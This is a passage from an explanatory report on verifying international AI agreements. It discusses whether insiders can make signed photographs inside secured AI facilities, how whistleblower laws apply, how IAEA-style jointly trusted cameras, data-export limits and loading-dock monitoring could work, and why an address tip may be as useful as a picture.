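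The inspectorate can reduce the danger by keeping the exact time to itself and telling the developer only that the picture was taken after November 1. Other governments would then have to take its word for the date. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the statements in a manifest to protect people while preserving evidence. In principle, the inspectorate could prove that the signed time falls after November 1 without revealing the day.

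That works only if the picture's contents don't reveal when it was taken. If technicians filled one rack on November 9 and replaced a broken door on November 11, a photograph showing both the full rack and the broken door must have been taken within that window of about two days, and the developer can check its door-access records for that period.

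## Could an insider use a signing device inside a secured AI facility?

The discussion so far assumes that the employee has a phone in the hall. Many sites allow this, but the sites that matter most to an AI agreement are also the most likely to keep phones out. Whether the employee can make a signed recording therefore depends on the building's rules.

### Four kinds of site

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, describes five levels of security for a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The first two levels include screen locks, visitor logs and security cameras, but they don't keep out the personal phones that nearly everyone in an ordinary office carries. An employee there could photograph a monitor with a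 signing phone that has a normal connection. A signed photo of the server racks would be stronger evidence, but it would be harder to take because the racks are usually somewhere else.

Commercial data centers rent space to many companies, and their rules mostly stop customers from recording each other's equipment. Equinix's *Scheduling a Data Center Tour* requires prior approval for any photography, video or sound recording, except photographs that customers take inside private spaces fully screened from other customers' spaces. EdgeConneX lets visitors photograph only their own equipment and offers them guest Wi-Fi. EdgeCore's *Rules and Regulations* forbid photographing or filming the data center, its entrances or its grounds without consent, and the company removes anyone who breaks them. HostDime's *US Data Center Policies and Guidelines* go further and bar cameras and personal recording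 devices without written approval.

Most of these rules restrict taking pictures, not carrying a phone. But the customer, here the developer, controls permission to photograph. A developer that rents a screened hall from Equinix can forbid its own staff to take pictures there, and one with undeclared racks presumably would.

A commercial site also keeps good records of who was there. QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* require permanent badge holders to swipe in and out on every visit, and visitors to register with security. If the inspectorate could obtain such records, it could check whether the employee was in the building on the day of the photograph.

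AI developers tend to publish less about phones in their own restricted areas. The best public guide is probably a second set of RAND benchmarks, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It covers the techniques and know-how behind a model, which someone can take out of the building after a conversation or a glance at a screen.

At level 3, staff may use only company-managed devices for AI research. This keeps personal phones off the research network, but employees can still carry them. At level 4, staff must leave phones, laptops, smartwatches and USB drives in storage outside the most sensitive areas, and guards or equipment screen them on the way in. There is no Wi-Fi, metal shielding blocks radio signals around certain systems, and exit screening covers photographs as well as drives and printouts. RAND's level 4 for weights also calls for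 removing the cameras and Wi-Fi parts from machines in the protected setup, so even the approved computers can't take a picture.

Both sets of benchmarks describe what each level of protection would require, not what any developer does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures in levels 1 and 2. A real restricted area could have protection anywhere from level 2 to level 4.

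One level 4 measure, the "canary trap", could mislead an inspector. The developer may give different people slightly different versions of a sensitive document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. Some details in these versions are deliberately false. If the employee photographed a training plan and one of its settings turned out to be wrong, the inspector couldn't conclude that the employee had forged it.

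### The government-style secure room

The strictest sites follow the rules for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room where US agencies and their contractors handle the most closely held intelligence. Those rules are set by ICD 705, a 2010 directive. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes a memo that requires compliance with the directive by the end of 2028.

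The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sort portable electronics by risk. A calculator is low-risk. A voice-only phone is medium-risk, because someone can physically disable the features that record or transmit. Cameras and ordinary smartphones are high-risk.

The official who accredits the room may admit a high-risk device that belongs to the government or a contractor, for official business, once somebody has reduced its risk to low. Anyone approved to bring in a device must agree that the government may seize it and examine it forensically. Outside the United States, personally owned devices are banned from these rooms. An employee's own signing phone has almost no chance of approval, and reducing its risk would probably mean disabling the camera or the radio,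 both of which it needs to make and date a signed picture.

AI developers don't generally work in SCIFs today, but some may soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard that would let developers reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft borrows from ICD 705 and calls for shielded enclosures without wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, without windows. The network would have no outside connection, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times.

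The draft's main use case is a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, which an international agreement might well restrict. The developer would have a legitimate reason for tight security, because foreign intelligence services would want to steal its models. The same security would keep an honest employee from recording a violation, and under the two-person rule a colleague would be watching.

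The table shows what each type of site would mean for the employee's phone. The last two rows describe benchmarks and standards, not particular buildings.

| Site | Personal phone | Recording | Connection for the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | Usually allowed | Depends on the employer | Normal |
| Commercial data center | Often allowed | Usually needs the operator's approval, except of the customer's own equipment at some sites | Varies, with guest Wi-Fi at some sites |
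| Restricted area at RAND's level 4 | Left outside | Exit screening looks for photographs | No Wi-Fi, and shielding in places |
| Government-style secure room | High-risk, so almost never allowed | Only with an approved device | None without special approval |

### Signing without a network

Even if the employee could take a phone into a shielded hall, the signature would show less precisely when the picture was taken. Apple's mode needs a time token from before the picture and another from after it, and Apple notes that the interval between them depends on local network conditions. At a data center with guest Wi-Fi, the tokens might be minutes apart. In a shielded hall, the phone would get no token between entering and leaving, so the picture could have been taken at any time during the visit. The employee would also have to carry the undeveloped negative out of the building before Apple's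 servers could turn it into a reference image.

Other devices can sign offline, but the inspector then has to rely more on the device, including its clock, whether that is the Pixel's trusted clock or the ordinary clock in a C2PA camera.

The developer could give the phone a connection so that it can fetch a time token and upload a picture. But the phone could then upload anything else too, which a level 4 site is meant to prevent.

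An approved computer inside the restricted area isn't a good substitute. The developer administers it, so its signature does little to rule out a forgery by the developer. A recording that incriminated the developer would be more credible, since the company would have no obvious reason to forge evidence against itself. However, an employee with administrator rights might have a reason to forge it.

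### When a signature counts against a picture

If a site keeps phones out, honest employees will rarely have signed pictures from inside it. A forger can still make one anywhere by using a signing camera to photograph a set or a screen. A valid signature on a picture said to come from a very secure site may therefore be a reason for suspicion.

The earlier example of 1,000 files shows how large the effect could be. Half of the 300 genuine files were signed, and with amateur forgers, a signed file had a 96% chance of being genuine. Now suppose all the files are said to come from inside a level 4 area, where only 1% of honest senders manage to sign anything, while forgers sign as often as before.

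| Who makes the forgeries | Signed genuine files | Signed forgeries | Chance that a signed file is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| A capable state | 3 | 350 | Under 1% |

If the likely forgers are amateurs, the signature is not evidence either way, because honest files and forgeries have one equally often. If the likely forger is a capable state, the signature is strong evidence against the picture being genuine. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the site enforcing its rules. Written policies and real habits often differ, so the inspectorate would want to know whether people at this site leave their phones outside. It should also ask how the device got in. If the answer is that the guards never check, former employees could confirm or contradict it.

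### What the law protects

Laws on whistleblowing mostly protect people for reporting something. They have much less to say about how the person obtained the evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing employees for reporting dangers or using contracts to silence them. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a technician who installs racks probably isn't covered. The report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so the law doesn't cover reports to an international inspectorate.

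SB 53 also protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Undeclared racks might break an international agreement without meeting either condition. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government. That law would help here if the United States had written the agreement into its own law.

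SB 53 does not give employees a right to make recordings. A company might fire an employee and say the reason was the phone in a no-phone area, not the report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. It might be able to prove that if it had always fired people for bringing in phones, but would find it harder if it had ignored dozens of them.

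The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive deals with this problem more directly. A person who makes a protected report isn't liable for how they acquired the information unless acquiring it was a crime in itself. The directive's preamble gives taking pictures of an organization's premises as an example of conduct this immunity can cover. National criminal law still governs trespassing and hacking. The directive also makes it lawful to disclose trade secrets if the report meets its conditions and the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

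Since August 2, 2026, the directive has covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. It doesn't automatically cover violations of an international agreement, and it protects reports made to the employer, national authorities and EU bodies. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an official report has led to no action. It also leaves the rules on classified information in place. So an employee in Dublin who photographed the racks might be well protected if they sent the picture to a national regulator, but might not be if they sent it straight to a treaty inspectorate.

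US federal law has a narrower exception for trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, without liability under trade secret law. The official must be from a federal, state or local government, which again excludes an international body. The act doesn't excuse otherwise illegal conduct, such as accessing material without authorization, or stop an employer from enforcing an ordinary rule against cameras.

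The main federal proposal specific to AI is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who tell federal authorities, Congress or their own managers about AI-related violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security vulnerabilities. It would cover many more workers than SB 53 does, including contractors, but like SB 53 it does not address recording.

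None of this would help someone much in a government-style room that held classified information, because taking a picture there and giving it to a foreign or international body could be a serious crime, whatever the picture showed.

### Cameras that both sides trust

An inspectorate that wants signed recordings from secure sites would do better to get its own cameras approved. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked this way for decades. It installs surveillance cameras at places such as spent-fuel pools, in sealed housings designed to reveal tampering. The cameras sign and encrypt their pictures, which inspectors later check for movements that the operator didn't declare.

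With such a camera, the inspectorate knows which device took the picture and where it was standing. It chose the view with the host's agreement, and it can examine the camera and its seals afterward. This makes it much easier than with the employee's phone to establish where a picture was taken and whether the scene was staged, and no employee has to take a risk.

The host can still interfere openly. In February 2021, Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep recording but withheld the footage, and in June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. The signatures couldn't prevent either step, but Iran was refusing publicly rather than violating the rules in secret, so other governments could draw their own conclusions.

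The host has to be sure that the camera won't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to produce false recordings. People who work on verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads call the first task *certification* and the second *authentication*. Each makes the other harder. If the inspector brings the device, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter, and if the host supplies it, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that lets the host control what it shows.

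The United Kingdom and Norway worked on this problem together from 2007. They built an instrument that measures gamma rays from a closed container to check whether it holds weapons-grade plutonium. The full measurement could reveal how a warhead is designed, so an *information barrier* inside the instrument hides it from the inspectors and shows them only a green or red light. They designed the instrument jointly and kept it simple so that each country could examine how it worked.

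Another common idea in this field is to make several identical devices and let chance decide which one to use. Suppose the developer supplies ten cameras. The inspectors pick one at random to install and take three of the others home to dismantle. If the developer has doctored two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors install a doctored one is 2/10. The chance that all three dismantled cameras then turn out to be clean is

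8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 2/3.

So the developer succeeds 2/10 × 2/3 of the time, or about 13%, and the inspectors catch it 53% of the time. Doctoring more cameras, or only one, doesn't improve the developer's chance of success. This assumes that the inspectors can recognize a doctored camera when they take it apart. That is hard with a modern chip, which is one reason to keep the equipment simple.

The host can't let the inspectors take home the camera that was in the hall without at least wiping it, because it may contain secrets. But the spare cameras have never been exposed to anything sensitive, so the inspectors can dismantle them freely.

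### How much can a camera send out?

For an AI developer, a camera on the wall is a risk even if it never points at a screen, because somebody might use its connection to send out other data. RAND's security level 4 for model weights limits the total data that leaves the protected area in a year, over all connections, to a small share of the weights' size, with 5% given as an example.

If the weights take up a terabyte, the limit is 50 gigabytes a year. A camera that sends one 500-kilobyte picture every ten minutes sends 52,560 pictures a year, or about 26 gigabytes, so two cameras would exceed the limit. If an inspectorate wanted live video from every aisle, the developer would have to give up the limit, which is one of its main defenses.

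The camera could instead send out only the hash of each picture and store the pictures on site in a box that neither side can open alone. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so a year of hashes takes up about 1.7 megabytes. In a dispute, both sides could open the box, and the inspectors could check the pictures against the hashes they already had. The developer couldn't alter a picture without being caught, and the inspectors would see nothing secret until the developer agreed to open the box. The developer could refuse, as Iran did with its footage, but the inspectors would know that it had.

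Placing the camera outside the secure area would avoid much of the problem. The US rules for SCIFs already allow a camera to watch the entrance, provided the whole system is outside the perimeter and viewers can't see classified information through the open door or read the codes people type in.

A camera in that position could be useful because AI chips are bulky in large numbers. QTS requires all equipment that enters or leaves its data centers to go through the receiving department. The training run on the employee's monitor needed about 96,000 chips. At 72 chips per rack, as in one common Nvidia design, that means bringing in more than 1,300 racks. A camera at the loading dock that missed nine racks out of ten would still record about 130, without needing to film a screen, a cable or a researcher's face.

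### What the AI-verification proposals say about cameras

Cameras play a supporting role in recent proposals for verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, none of which depends mainly on watching the hall. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

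Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a halt to the most dangerous AI development, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would gather large numbers of AI chips into monitored facilities. The draft lists tamper-proof cameras among the possible ways to monitor these facilities, along with resident inspectors, controls in the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

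Cameras make sense in a secondary role because a rack that is training a forbidden model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. A camera can show that the racks are there and that nobody has opened them, but inspectors need information from the chips or the network to tell what the racks are doing. A camera can protect that information by showing that nobody has unplugged the monitoring devices or moved chips to another room.

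Some highly secure sites could probably accommodate this equipment only if their designers planned for it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes level 5 facilities for running trained models, with fixed software, restricted physical access and one-way data links. Adding an inspector's camera later would mean changing a design whose security depends on having as few parts as possible. Thiergart and colleagues similarly say their standard concentrates on measures that developers can't retrofit at short notice. If governments want cameras in the secure AI facilities of 2029, they may need to tell developers while the facilities are still being designed.

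### A picture or an address?

Jointly trusted cameras can watch only the sites that the inspectorate knows about, so it still needs somebody to tell it about an undeclared hall. An employee can do that without a picture, because a description such as "the second basement of building 4, behind the battery room" is enough to send inspectors to the right door.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret reactor site near Dimona, gave *The Sunday Times* about 60 photographs from inside it. The photographs had no digital signatures. The newspaper had nuclear experts study them and question Vanunu in detail about the work. Israeli agents abducted him before the story came out, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Inspectors never got into the site.

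In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group's source is still disputed, but it mattered little once others knew where to look. Analysts found the sites in satellite images, and IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, where they could measure and photograph the facility for themselves.

An employee can memorize an address, so they don't have to bring a device past a guard or create a file whose time and viewpoint narrow down the suspects. Sharing the address may still break a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't break a rule against recording. The inspectorate also eventually gets better evidence, because its own people inspect the hall with their own equipment.

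An address makes more work for the inspectorate, though, because anyone can invent one, and an inspectorate that can visit only a few sites a year has to decide which tips to believe. It can check some tips from a distance, since a hall with 96,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city and needs a lot of cooling equipment. A smaller hall inside a large declared campus would be much harder to spot. A photograph might help the inspectorate choose between two tips, even if it could never prove a violation. The inspectorate also needs the legal right to visit an undeclared site. International inspectors had no such right at Dimona, and an insider's evidence did not lead to an inspection there.

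A recording is also more valuable when the evidence could disappear quickly. A developer that removed 20 racks a day would need more than two months to clear out 1,300, so inspectors who arrived within a week or two would still find most of them, and a camera at the loading dock or a satellite might capture the trucks. But someone could stop the training run and delete its logs within minutes of hearing that inspectors were coming. A recording made at the time would be most valuable for the training run, but the employee could record only a screen, and a signature on a picture of a screen proves little about the run.
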